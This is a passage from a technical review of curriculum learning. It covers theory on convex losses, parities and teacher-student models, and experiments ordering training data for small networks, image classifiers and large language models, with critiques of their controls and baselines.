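Proofs exist for convex problems, but they cover only the speed of training. Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, define the difficulty of an example as its loss under the best possible model. They prove that in linear regression, the expected progress of an SGD step towards that model is smaller for more difficult examples. (The paper's abstract mistakenly states the opposite.) Weinshall and Amir (2018), in *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, extend the result to the hinge loss, which support vector machines use.

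The reason is easiest to see with a single weight and an input of 1. Suppose the weight is a distance $\lambda$ from its best value, and the label is equally likely to lie $\Psi$ above or $\Psi$ below the best prediction. After one step on the squared error, the expected squared distance is

$$(1-2\eta)^2\lambda^2+4\eta^2\Psi^2$$

The first term is the progress and the second is noise from the label. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, an example with $\Psi=0$ reduces the squared distance to 0.64, one with $\Psi=1$ reduces it to 0.68, and one with $\Psi=3$ leaves it unchanged.

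Weinshall and Amir also show that, among equally difficult examples, those with higher *current* loss give faster progress when steps are small. This helps explain why some practitioners succeed by concentrating on examples the model gets wrong, while others succeed with easy ones. Those who favour hard examples measure difficulty against the current model, while those who favour easy ones ideally measure it against the best model.

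These theorems compare different examples at the same step, not different orders of the same examples. Suppose the one-weight model trains on one easy example ($\Psi=0$) and one hard example ($\Psi=1$). The expected squared distance at the end is 0.450 if the easy example comes first and 0.435 if the hard one does. The anti-curriculum order does better because the second step shrinks the noise left by the first. So the convex result, much like the selection rules in the previous section, is a reason to prefer easy examples, but a weaker reason to put them first. Weinshall and Amir also note that SGD reaches the global optimum of these problems without a curriculum.

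### Parities and the value of seeing sparse inputs first

The strongest theorem in favour of ordering concerns parities. An input is a string of $d$ bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a fixed set of $k$ of these bits. The label is therefore +1 when an even number of those $k$ bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The learner has to discover which $k$ bits determine the label. With $d=100$ and $k=5$, there are about 75 million possible sets.

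On dense inputs, where each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, gradient descent gets almost no information about which bits are relevant. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, explain that any two different parities then have zero covariance. A guess with four of the five relevant bits is as uncorrelated with the label as a guess with none, so there is no gradual improvement for gradient descent to follow. The difficulty is specific to this way of learning, since Gaussian elimination solves the problem efficiently from about $d$ examples.

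Sparse inputs, in which most bits are +1, do give a signal. If $\mu$ is the average value of a bit, the covariance between a single bit and the label is

$$\mu^{k-1}-\mu^{k+1}$$

for a relevant bit and zero for an irrelevant one. On dense inputs $\mu=0$, so both are zero. With $\mu=0.98$, an input of 100 bits has one negative bit on average, and when it has exactly one, the label is −1 only if that bit is relevant. For $k=5$, each relevant bit then has a correlation of about 0.43 with the label.

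Networks that Cornacchia and Mossel trained only on sparse inputs reached zero training loss but still made many errors on dense inputs, which hardly ever occur in a sparse sample. Their curriculum therefore starts with sparse inputs and moves to dense ones. With this curriculum, a small network learned the parity of 20 bits out of 100 in 16,000 epochs, while the same network trained on dense inputs throughout was no better than guessing after 25,000. The error on dense inputs stayed at one half during the sparse phase and fell quickly after the switch.

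The curriculum learner in this comparison had sparse examples that the other learner lacked, so the comparison does not test order alone. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) remove that advantage in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* by having both learners draw on one dataset, in which a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs are sparse and the rest dense. The curriculum learner identifies the sparse inputs by counting negative bits, which requires no knowledge of the relevant set. It trains on those inputs first, then on the whole dataset.

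For a fixed $k$ of at least 6 and $\rho$ below about $d^{-4}$, a two-layer network trained with the curriculum provably learns the parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to $d$. Without the curriculum, no fully connected network of similar size can learn it in fewer than about $d^2$ steps, because sparse examples are so rare in a shuffled batch that their contribution to the gradient is too small to distinguish from the noise.

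The theorem proves a gap between the number of training steps needed with the curriculum and without it. It assumes a dataset so large that training never uses an example twice, so the loss on each new batch is an unbiased estimate of the population risk and there is nothing to overfit. The curriculum lowers both the training loss and the population risk. Its advantage is therefore a smaller optimisation error, and the result gives no reason to distrust a low training loss.

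The step count also leaves out the work of finding the sparse examples. The proof requires a dataset of at least $d/\rho$ examples for each example in a batch, which is ten billion for $d=100$ and $\rho=d^{-4}$. The lower bound is for SGD with noise added to clipped gradients, because nobody has a technique for proving such bounds for plain SGD. The positive result is for a network whose two layers are trained one after the other, with a loss that simplifies the proof.

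Another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on training loss. Abbe and colleagues trained ordinary four-hidden-layer networks on fixed datasets in which five of the 100 input bits were relevant. With or without the curriculum, they stopped when the training loss fell below 0.01. The curriculum networks needed fewer examples to become nearly perfect on new data, and the difference was largest when 1% of the inputs were sparse. When a dataset had enough examples for the curriculum networks but too few for the others, the order of the data changed how well networks with similarly low training loss generalised. In other runs, on fresh examples, the curriculum was harmful when half of the inputs were sparse. Shuffled batches presumably contain plenty of signal in that case.

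### A function that defeats the curriculum

Parities suit this curriculum because the same bits are relevant in sparse and dense inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel construct functions, which they call Hamming mixtures, whose relevant bits change with the input's density. The label is the parity of one set of bits when the share of +1 bits is below a threshold, and the parity of a completely different set when it is above. A curriculum that starts well below the threshold teaches the network the first set but nothing about the second, which determines the label once training moves to dense inputs above the threshold.

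Cornacchia and Mossel prove that if the second set grows with $d$, every curriculum with a fixed number of stages that ends on dense inputs fails for some threshold. At that threshold, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps. Because the threshold depends on the curriculum, the theorem does not give a single function on which all these curricula fail. They conjecture that a curriculum that shifts the inputs gradually, passing through every level of sparsity, would succeed.

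### What a later stage remembers

Many real tasks involve a few informative features among many irrelevant ones, though it is rarely known in advance which are which. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) studies a simple version of this problem. A "teacher" rule labels each input using only half of its features, and a one-layer "student" network has to learn the rule. The irrelevant features are zero in easy examples and vary randomly in hard ones. The paper's equations track the student's expected accuracy when the number of features is very large.

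When the student sees each example once, easy-to-hard order gives a modest final gain over shuffling, provided the step size and other settings are tuned separately for each order. For some small datasets the *anti-curriculum*, or hard-to-easy order, is best, and over a sizeable range both orders beat shuffling. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that clean examples may be more useful at the end when noisy ones would disrupt earlier learning, as also happened in the one-weight regression model. Starting from large random weights also makes the anti-curriculum the best order. Such reversals may explain some of the disagreement between experiments.

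The benefit disappears if the student can revisit its examples until each stage converges. Because the loss is convex, the final weights then depend only on the data in the last stage. To retain information from the first stage, Saglietti and colleagues add a penalty on the squared distance between the weights in the second stage and those at the end of the first. When this penalty is tuned, the curriculum clearly beats shuffled training, and in most settings the anti-curriculum does too.

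That gain comes from changing the objective, not from minimising the old one better. The penalty also lets the learner use the labels "easy" and "hard", which the shuffled baseline does not use. A fairer baseline would use them too, for example by giving easy examples more weight.

### Small networks that get stuck

A convex model has no bad local minima, so it cannot be used to test the second half of Bengio and colleagues' hypothesis. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) analyses a problem with bad local minima. The inputs form four clusters, arranged as a cross in two directions, and the many other input directions are irrelevant to the label. Opposite clusters share a label. A two-layer network needs at least four hidden neurons to solve the problem, one for each cluster. With exactly four, random starting weights often lead two neurons to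 the same cluster, which leaves another cluster uncovered, and further training cannot correct this.

The curriculum makes the first tenth of the examples easier by moving the clusters further apart, up to three times the normal distance, and then gradually removes the extra distance. A control run gets the same easy examples scattered at random through training. At intermediate noise levels, the curriculum covers more clusters than the control and ends at a lower loss, so here the order changes which solution training finds. With very high noise, neither order works in the available time. With very low noise, the curriculum can do slightly worse, because the easy examples suppress random fluctuations that would have helped a badly placed neuron escape.

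Adding neurons has much the same effect as adding a curriculum. A network with many more than four neurons is likely to have at least one well-placed neuron for each cluster from the start, which leaves the curriculum little to improve. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that the gain from a curriculum also shrank in sufficiently large networks trained on artificially corrupted image datasets. They suggest this is one reason curricula seldom help in deep learning, where networks are usually much larger than the task requires. They acknowledge that curricula have helped some very large models, but suggest that these models may still be small relative to their tasks.

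### A curriculum in the labels

In all of these cases, someone has to decide which examples are easy. Progressive distillation, a training method for small networks, avoids this by keeping the inputs shuffled and changing the labels. It is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns from the outputs of a larger teacher network. The student learns first from copies of the teacher saved partway through the teacher's training, and later from the finished version.

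Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, tested this on parities with six relevant bits out of 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed near chance for about ten million steps and then rose sharply. They saved copies of the teacher at the beginning, middle and end of that rise, and trained each student first on one copy's outputs and then on the final teacher's. Only the student that started with the middle copy reached 100% accuracy. That copy's outputs were correlated with the individual relevant bits, a signal that was absent from the true labels and faded as the teacher improved. This made the middle copy more useful than the later, more accurate one, for the same reason that sparse inputs were useful.

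This matches the paper's theory, in which, for a fixed $k$ and a fixed target error, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $d^2$ when the student learns from the intermediate copy, but at least as $d^{k-1}$ when it learns from the labels. A nearly perfect teacher offers little improvement on the labels, because its outputs are almost identical to them. Panigrahi and colleagues used fresh examples at every step and made the teacher's outputs almost as definite as hard labels, so neither overfitting nor the usual benefits of soft labels can explain the student's gain. The gain is again in optimisation, and the comparison excludes the millions of steps used to train the teacher.

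### When order is free

In the two-step example at the start of this section, order mattered because one training example pulled $\theta$ towards 1 and the other towards 0. If both had pulled towards the same value, with the same curvatures, one step would have multiplied the distance to that value by 0.8 and the other by 0.2, so the final distance would have been the same in either order.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, work out what happens with two tasks, A and B, and a linear model with many weights. Suppose first that the tasks agree on the correct weights and that training on each continues until nothing changes. Training on A then removes the part of the weight error that lies in the directions covered by A's inputs, and leaves the rest alone. Training on B does the same for B's directions. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the projections onto those directions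 and $\delta$ is the initial error, the errors left by the two orders differ by

$$(P_BP_A-P_AP_B)\,\delta$$

This is zero if the two sets of directions are perpendicular or if one contains the other. It is longest when they meet at 45 degrees, where it is half as long as $\delta$. It shrinks towards zero as the examples of each task cover more of the directions that matter, and alternating between the tasks for long enough also removes it. If the tasks have different correct weights, longer stages do not help. The final weights fit the last task wherever the two conflict, whereas interleaved training reaches a compromise weighted by the number of examples.

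With a limited budget of $T$ steps per task, each stage removes only some of the error. Let $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ be the curvature matrices of the two losses. For small steps and tasks that agree, the error after A then B differs from the error after interleaved training by approximately

$$-\frac{\eta^2T}{4}(\Sigma_A-\Sigma_B)^2\delta+\frac{\eta^2T^2}{2}(\Sigma_B\Sigma_A-\Sigma_A\Sigma_B)\delta$$

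Reversing the task order flips the sign of the second term and leaves the first unchanged. Because the second grows as $T^2$ and the first only as $T$, training in separate blocks can be worse than interleaving at one budget and better at another. The two terms need not have opposite signs, and the effect changed sign in only 72% of the task pairs that Chen and colleagues simulated, although they write that it "must" do so.

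When the comparison is between A-then-B and B-then-A, the first term cancels, so any change of sign has to come from higher-order terms that the formula omits. A model with two weights shows that this can happen. Task A has the single input $(1, 0)$ and task B the single input $(0.71, 0.71)$, and the same weights are correct for both. The starting weights are off by $(1,-1)$, which makes the prediction for A wrong by 1 and the prediction for B correct. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error on the task in training. The total squared error on the two tasks is then:

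| Steps per task | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Until nothing changes | 0.25 | 0.50 |

It is better to train on A last when each task gets 10 steps or fewer, because most of the error is then on A. With 11 or more steps per task, training on A also makes the predictions for B worse, so it is better to train on B last to correct them.

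Chen and colleagues use the linear model to predict signs but not sizes, because the language models in their fine-tuning runs depart measurably from it. The linear model still gives a reason to compare data orders at several training budgets, since the best order at one budget may not be the best at the next.

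## Curriculum experiments on small networks and image classifiers

Researchers trained networks on easy examples first long before anyone proved theorems about the practice. The main experiments on small networks and image classifiers date from 1993 to 2021. Their networks are tiny by the standards of 2026, and the current question is whether the order of examples matters for large language models. The older experiments still matter because people cite them as evidence that order improves generalisation, and because the last of them showed which comparisons are needed to test a curriculum.

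### A network that had to start small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word of a sentence. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and receives its own previous internal state as an extra input, which serves as its memory. The sentences came from an artificial grammar in which verbs had to agree with their subjects, even when a relative clause separated them, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls".

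When the network trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start, it failed, even on the training sentences. Elman then split the input into five phases of 10,000 sentences each, with five passes through each phase. The first phase had only simple sentences, and the share of complex sentences rose by 25 percentage points in each later phase, reaching 100% in the fifth. This time the network learned the grammar. The average cosine between its predicted next-word probabilities and the frequencies in the data was 0.852, where 1 would be perfect. The network also did well on new sentences.

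Staging improved both the fit to the training data and the predictions on new sentences. If this result holds, it is evidence against shuffling, but not against training loss as a guide to generalisation.

In a second experiment, Elman kept the full mixture throughout and restricted the network's memory instead, erasing its internal state after every third or fourth word and lengthening the interval in stages. The first phase took 12 passes instead of five, but the final performance was as good. Reordering the data was therefore only one of two methods that worked, which makes the role of data order less clear.

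Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, did not reproduce the advantage of starting small. Their recurrent networks learned languages of this kind without starting on simplified input, and holding back the complex sentences often made learning worse. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, reached the same conclusion about limited memory. They also found that starting small hindered learning more as they made the artificial languages more like English.

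Elman's networks failed to learn from the full mixture with several architectures and learning settings, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the failure. But once someone else can train the same kind of network on the full mixture, Elman's result shows only that training in stages is one way to succeed.

### Shapes and Wikipedia

Bengio and colleagues revived the idea in 2009. Their smallest curriculum experiment trained a perceptron (a simple linear classifier) on 200 examples, used once each, either in random order or easiest first. Over 500 repetitions, the easy-first order gave significantly lower error on new data. Both orders used the same number of examples from the same source, which is not true of the larger experiments. But with only 200 updates, the experiment tests learning speed. One of the two definitions of "easy" also relied on knowing the correct boundary, as in their support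 vector machine experiment.

In the shape-recognition task, a network with three hidden layers had to label small grey images as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. An easier set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Under the curriculum, the network trained on the easier set until a chosen "switch epoch", then on the full variety of shapes. The baseline network trained on the full variety from the start. Both trained for at most 256 epochs of 10,000 images each. Bengio and colleagues tried 20 random starts for each setting, and the lowest test error came from switching at epoch 128, the latest switch they tried. They show the error rates only in a box plot, with a scale from 15% to 21%.

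They had tuned the learning rate (the step size) and network size for the baseline, which if anything put the curriculum at a disadvantage. But the baseline never saw the easier images, so they trained another network on the two sets mixed together. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum and about as well as a curriculum that switched at epoch 16, so extra images alone do not explain the whole gain.

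The mixed network is still an imperfect control because it trained on easy shapes until the end, whereas the curriculum network finished on images like those in the test. A network trained first on the mixture and then on the target images would have shown whether the benefit came from starting with easy shapes or from finishing on the target images.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that the two schedules led to different local minima, as they would expect from their analogy with continuation methods. However, early stopping could have ended either run before the network reached a minimum of its training loss.

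Their language model scored candidates for the last word of a five-word window, using 631 million windows from Wikipedia as training data. The curriculum's first pass used only the roughly 270 million windows made up entirely of the 5,000 most frequent words. Each later pass added 5,000 words to the vocabulary, up to 20,000. The baseline used the full 20,000-word vocabulary, and therefore all the data, from the beginning.

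The curriculum model started out worse than the baseline but overtook it after about a billion updates, shortly after reaching the full vocabulary. The final average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 for the curriculum model and 2.83 for the baseline. If these are natural logarithms, the correct word typically ranked about 16th out of 20,000 with the curriculum and 17th without it.

The difference is statistically significant but small, and probably reflects faster optimisation. The network had about a million parameters, or one for every 600 windows, so it had little room to overfit. Bengio and colleagues did not try a training set that grew at the same pace but in random order. Without that control, nobody can tell whether starting with frequent words helped or whether any smaller training set early on would have done as well.

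### Scores from another network

Weinshall and colleagues compared their curricula for image classifiers with schedules that put hard examples first or ordered examples arbitrarily. The classifiers always learned faster with the curriculum, but their final accuracy improved only sometimes, mainly when the task was hard, the network was small or the regularisation was strong.

Hacohen and Weinshall found that the earlier study had not tuned the learning rate. A curriculum begins with a small part of the data, which they argue acts like a higher learning rate early in training, so the curriculum might have performed better only because the original learning rate was poorly chosen. They repeated the experiment and tuned the learning rate separately for each condition.

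Two methods were used to rank the images. In the transfer method, a network pretrained on ImageNet turned each image into a list of features, and a classifier trained on those features gave a confidence score, so the ranking used information from a much larger dataset. The self-taught method trained the network in the ordinary way, used its confidence in each image as the score, and then trained the same network again from scratch. This requires an extra training run but no extra data.

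The first test used 3,000 images of small mammals in five classes and was repeated 50 times. Networks trained with a curriculum based on transfer scores learned faster and reached higher final accuracy than those trained the ordinary way. A random curriculum, which enlarged the training set by the same pacing function but ordered the images at random, did about as well as ordinary training, so the gain came from the ranking and not from the growing dataset alone. The transfer-score curriculum also beat ordinary training on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with a larger gain on the harder CIFAR-100.

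### More than 25,000 models

The largest of these studies is Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur's *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), which covered more than 25,000 trained models. They first tested whether networks learn examples in a consistent order when the data are shuffled, a question the earlier papers had skipped. They counted an image as learned from the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly. Across 142 combinations of architecture and training procedure on CIFAR-10, similar networks learned the images in a similar order. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, had learning orders much closer to each other's than to those of fully connected networks.

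Difficulty is therefore a fairly stable property of an image, at least within a family of networks. The result may also help explain why curricula often add little, since shuffled training already follows something like an easy-to-hard order. Showing the easy images first left the learned order almost unchanged, but an anti-curriculum made the network learn hard images sooner.

Several ways of scoring difficulty agreed closely, except that one network's training loss no longer matched the other scores after 180 epochs. Wu and colleagues suspect that the network had memorised the training set, so its loss was near zero on every image and no longer separated easy images from hard ones.

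The curricula themselves used the c-score, which measures how reliably networks classify an image correctly after training only on other images from the same dataset. Because the image is held out, it cannot appear easy merely because the networks memorised it.

The pacing functions came from six families, including a single jump, a straight line and an exponential curve. Each had two settings: $b$, the fraction of the data available at the start, and $a$, the fraction of the training time that passes before all the data are available. For $N$ images and $T$ steps, the linear version makes

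$$g(t)=Nb+N(1-b)\,\frac{t}{aT}$$

images available at step $t$, up to a maximum of $N$. With 45,000 images, 35,200 steps, $b=0.2$ and $a=0.4$, training starts on 9,000 images and reaches the full set at step 14,080. Some schedules had $a=1.6$ and so never reached the full set. The linear one with $b=0.2$ ends at 70% of the data, which makes it partly a form of data selection.

Wu and colleagues tested 180 pacing functions, combining six families, six values of $a$ and five values of $b$. They ran each one with examples in easy-first, hard-first and random order. The random curriculum is the key control. If a curriculum beats ordinary training but only ties with the random curriculum, the gain comes from the growing dataset and not from the difficulty scores.

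### Allowing for the best of 180

With 180 schedules to choose from, some will beat ordinary training by luck. If the accuracy of identical runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the average of three runs has a standard deviation of 0.17 points. The best of 180 such averages will then typically be about 0.47 points above the mean, even if every schedule is equally good. Choosing the winner on a validation set does not remove this advantage, because a network from a lucky run really is slightly better.

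Wu and colleagues therefore gave ordinary training the same number of attempts, running it 540 times, and calculated three baselines. The first was the mean of all 540 runs. The second was the best average among 180 groups of three runs, which matches the search over pacing functions. The third was the average of the three best runs.

Many schedules of all three orders beat the first baseline, but none significantly beat the baselines that accounted for the search over schedules. Random curricula produced the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100. Schedules that started with all the data and gradually removed examples did not help either.

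That result came from training a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, for 35,200 steps, or 100 ordinary passes through the data. The results changed when Wu and colleagues shortened the training or corrupted the labels. They plot the accuracies without printing the values, so the table gives only the direction of each result.

| Data | Steps | Ordinary passes | Easy-first curriculum against ordinary training |
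|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 35,200 | 100 | No significant gain |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 17,600 | 50 | No gain |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 1,760 | 5 | Better |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 352 | 1 | Better, by a wider margin |
| CIFAR-100, 20% to 80% of labels shuffled | 35,200 | 100 | Much better |
| FOOD101 (75,000 photographs of food) | 29,600 | 100 | No significant gain |
| FOOD101 | 1,480 | 5 | Better |
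| FOOD101N (310,000 photographs, some mislabelled) | 121,100 | 100 | Better |

The first row conflicts with Hacohen and Weinshall, who found higher final accuracy with curricula on the same two datasets. Their main network was smaller, which fits the earlier finding that curricula help small networks more, and their transfer scores contained information from ImageNet. The studies also set learning rates differently. Wu and colleagues used one schedule for every order, although Hacohen and Weinshall had argued that each condition needs its own, so some of the curricula might have done better with tuning. Such mismatches are common in this literature. *CurBench*, a benchmark for curriculum methods, gives the example of two papers that used the same dataset and network but cannot be compared because one had standard labels and the other imbalanced ones.

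Even so, Wu and colleagues tested far more schedules, and their baselines accounted for the number tested. Their results are the better evidence for standard image classifiers with clean labels and enough training time.

### Gains on a short budget

The gain from the curriculum appears at 352 and 1,760 steps but is gone by 17,600 steps. Ordinary training catches up when it runs longer, which suggests that the curriculum reduced optimisation error.

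Many of the best schedules for short runs kept the available data small for much of the run, which supports this reading. A schedule that stayed at 10% of the images for all 352 steps would show 4,500 images about ten times each, while ordinary training would show 45,000 images once each. If fewer distinct images give a better network, training must have been limited by the number of steps rather than the amount of data.

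Wu and colleagues do not report the loss on the full training set for the runs they compare, so readers cannot check whether the better network also had the lower training loss. This omission matters less than usual at 352 steps, because the ordinary network has trained on each image only once and has had little chance to memorise it. A network restricted to a tenth of the images has not trained on the rest at all. For both networks, the loss on the full training set should be close to the loss on new images, so the one that generalises better very probably has the lower training loss as well. The short-budget result would then be evidence against shuffling, but not against using training loss as a guide.

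Part of the gain may not depend on difficulty. At 352 steps, the random curriculum also consistently beat ordinary training, though the easy-first curriculum did better than both. If a small early dataset acts like a higher learning rate, a better learning rate might have given ordinary training some of the same benefit.

The step count also excludes the computation needed to produce the scores. A low-compute version of the c-score in the paper's appendix trains four smaller networks for 30 epochs, each on three quarters of the images. That adds up to 90 passes through the data to prepare for a run that lasts one pass. Scoring could save computation overall only if many later runs reused the scores.

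### Gains when labels are wrong

The gain under label noise has a different explanation, because it appears at the full 35,200 steps. Wu and colleagues shuffled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, recomputed the scores on the corrupted data and repeated the whole search. The easy-first curriculum beat ordinary training and the other two orders by a large margin at every noise level.

Mislabelled images rank as hard because networks trained on the other images predict different labels for them. The easy end of the ranking therefore consists mostly of correctly labelled images. With 20% and 60% label noise, the best schedules amounted to ignoring the mislabelled images throughout training. A schedule that shows the same easy 40% of the images throughout has no meaningful order, so it is a form of data selection, and it helps because it excludes mislabelled images.

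The missing training losses matter more here. With 60% of the labels shuffled, a perfect classifier would disagree with about 59% of the labels in the training set. A large network that trains on everything for long enough can get its training error well below that by memorising wrong labels, and it will generalise worse as a result. The curriculum network therefore probably had the higher loss on the full training set, which would make this a real case against using training loss as a guide to generalisation.

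But this inference is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues chose when to stop each run by its accuracy on validation images. The ordinary network may have stopped before it memorised many wrong labels, when its training loss could also have been high. A plot of test loss against full-set training loss for both networks would have shown whether the inference holds.

At 40% noise, none of the schedules started with exactly 60% of the data, so the search could not include the one that kept only the clean share throughout. The curriculum still clearly did better, which suggests that the cut does not have to match the noise level exactly. The FOOD101N result extends the finding to accidental labelling mistakes, though Wu and colleagues trained only one network per schedule on that dataset.

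## Curriculum experiments on large language models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, for example by fine-tuning it on a few thousand worked answers. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) explain in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* that pretraining usually makes a single pass through the text, because new text is plentiful and repeating old text is inefficient. Curricula helped Wu and colleagues' image classifiers most when training lasted a single pass, so curricula look promising for pretraining.

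The resemblance is only partial. One pass through the image data took 352 steps, while one pass through 10 billion tokens takes about 9,000 steps at a typical batch size. Wu and colleagues' schedules also kept the easy images available while adding harder ones. In a single pass through sorted text, a language model trains on the easy part only once and finishes on whatever text comes last in the order.

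Training for a single pass also limits what a curriculum experiment can show about training loss. The model has little chance to memorise anything, as in the one-pass image runs, so a curriculum that lowers the loss on new text of the same kind very probably lowers the training loss too.

However, many of these studies evaluate models on benchmarks (sets of test questions) or by their loss on unusually good text. Neither is new text sampled from the training mixture, so a model could do better on them without doing better on new samples from the mixture.

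### Sorting text from easy to hard

For *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each model had 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens. They sorted documents by six measures of difficulty, including how well the text compresses, how varied its vocabulary is and how easy it is to read. Scoring 10 billion tokens cost less than two dollars per measure, so the expense of scoring is not the obstacle here that it was for short image runs.

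The sorted runs mostly pulled ahead early, and their lead narrowed towards the end. In the successful settings, they matched the shuffled baseline in 18% to 45% fewer steps. The lead lasted longer when training started with sorted data and then switched to shuffled data. After 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary and another 10 billion shuffled, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 2.6% above the baseline. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.0% from 20 billion sorted tokens followed by 20 billion shuffled ones.

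Some of these comparisons change the data as well as the order. One pacing function drew about a quarter of its tokens from the hardest tenth of the pool and under 1% from the easiest tenth. The largest gain from a curriculum phase, 3.5%, came from restarting at the sorted run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), which skipped the hardest documents, since they came later in the run.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a control in three settings where accuracy had peaked early. They shuffled the data used before the peak and trained a new model on it. This model did better than the ordinary baseline, so leaving out the hardest documents had helped. It still did worse than the model trained on sorted data, a difference they attribute to the order.

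That last step is uncertain because they chose these settings for the sorted runs' high peaks, which were probably partly luck. A retrained model would tend to fall short of those peaks even if order made no difference. Retraining the sorted runs as well would have settled this, but Zhang and colleagues repeated only six settings, with three runs each, and those six included only one of the three settings chosen here. The repeats do support the advantage over the shuffled baseline.

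The benchmarks also measure models this small poorly. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 19% on ARC-Challenge and 18% on OpenBookQA, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four answers, and 49% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. Three of the eight tests in the average therefore provide little information about these models. Zhang and colleagues preferred benchmarks to loss because they consider loss a poor guide to what a model can do. But without the losses, nobody can tell whether their better models also had lower training loss.

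Elgaar and Amiri trained for much longer, on 300 billion tokens, and kept the set of passages fixed so that only the order differed. They used six sizes of Pythia, a series of models built for studying training, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. They sorted passages by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained only with the shuffled and verb-variety orders.

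In models of up to 160 million parameters, the shuffled runs' loss rose again late in training, and a few directions came to dominate the output layer, a sign that the layer was too small for its task. The sorted runs mostly avoided this concentration. In the smallest models, their gradients were also less noisy, varying less between batches relative to their average size. By 410 million parameters the differences had narrowed, and Elgaar and Amiri do not claim a lasting advantage at 1 billion. This fits the pattern in image classifiers, where curricula helped small networks most. The results also give no reason to distrust training loss, since the shuffled models' deterioration was visible in the loss itself.

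In a control run with a 31-million-parameter model, reversing the verb-variety order removed much of the accuracy advantage, so the direction mattered. The reason is less clear, because the training text mixes many sources, and sorting by word frequency put computer code early and general web pages late. The effect could have come from the order of the sources rather than the difficulty of the language.

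The results are also noisy. On one grammar test, the verb-variety order beat shuffling by about 9 percentage points on average across five model sizes, though not at 410 million parameters. That average is hard to interpret because neighbouring sizes can differ by more than 40 points. On another grammar test, models trained in word-frequency order scored 70.0% at 31 million parameters, 26.6% at 70 million and 71.7% at 160 million. Elgaar and Amiri repeated training with three different random seeds only for the two smallest sizes, and they selected the grammar tests that showed recurring differences.

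### Saving the best data for last

Developers rarely sort a whole corpus by difficulty. More often, they train mainly on ordinary web text and raise the share of high-quality text near the end. For example, *MiniLingua* (2025), a developers' report on a small model for European languages, describes a final 10% of pretraining in which high-quality data made up 30% of the mixture and the learning rate fell linearly to zero.

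The training loss dropped sharply in that final stage. The report attributes the drop to the high-quality text, which is easier to predict. The running loss in such a run is a poor measure of progress because it is computed on different text at different times. People can misread the loss curve as a result, and comparing models on one fixed set of text would avoid this.

Putting the best data last conflicts with shrinking the learning rate. Developers reduce the rate towards the end of training so that noise in individual batches has less effect on the parameters, but the model then also learns less from those batches. A common schedule lowers the rate from its peak to almost zero along half a cosine wave. If all the gradients were equally large, the last tenth of the data would then account for only about 0.2% of the parameters' total movement, compared with 10% under a constant learning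 rate.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, using 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens. They sorted documents from worst to best by an automatic quality score, and they call this a curriculum although it doesn't run from easy to hard. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks. "Hold, then decay" keeps the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it only near the end.

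| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best data last | Best data first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.80 | 49.37 | 45.79 |
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 | 47.63 |
| Hold, then decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | not reported |
| Constant, with late checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 | not reported |

With a constant learning rate, putting the best data last added 1.57 points, but the model was still 1.19 points worse than one trained on shuffled data with the hold-then-decay schedule. Averaging the parameters of the last six checkpoints is one way to avoid the conflict, because it removes much of the noise without shrinking the steps. Combining this averaging with the best-data-last order beat the strongest ordinary recipe by 0.39 points (last row).

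A milder learning-rate decay also helped. The best final learning rate was close to zero for shuffled data, but about a third of the peak when the best data came last. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate learning rate for each order, as Hacohen and Weinshall had argued in work on images. In a two-stage setting with 29 billion tokens of ordinary text and 5 billion of better text, the best combination of mild decay, averaging and sorting gained 1.6 to 1.7 points.

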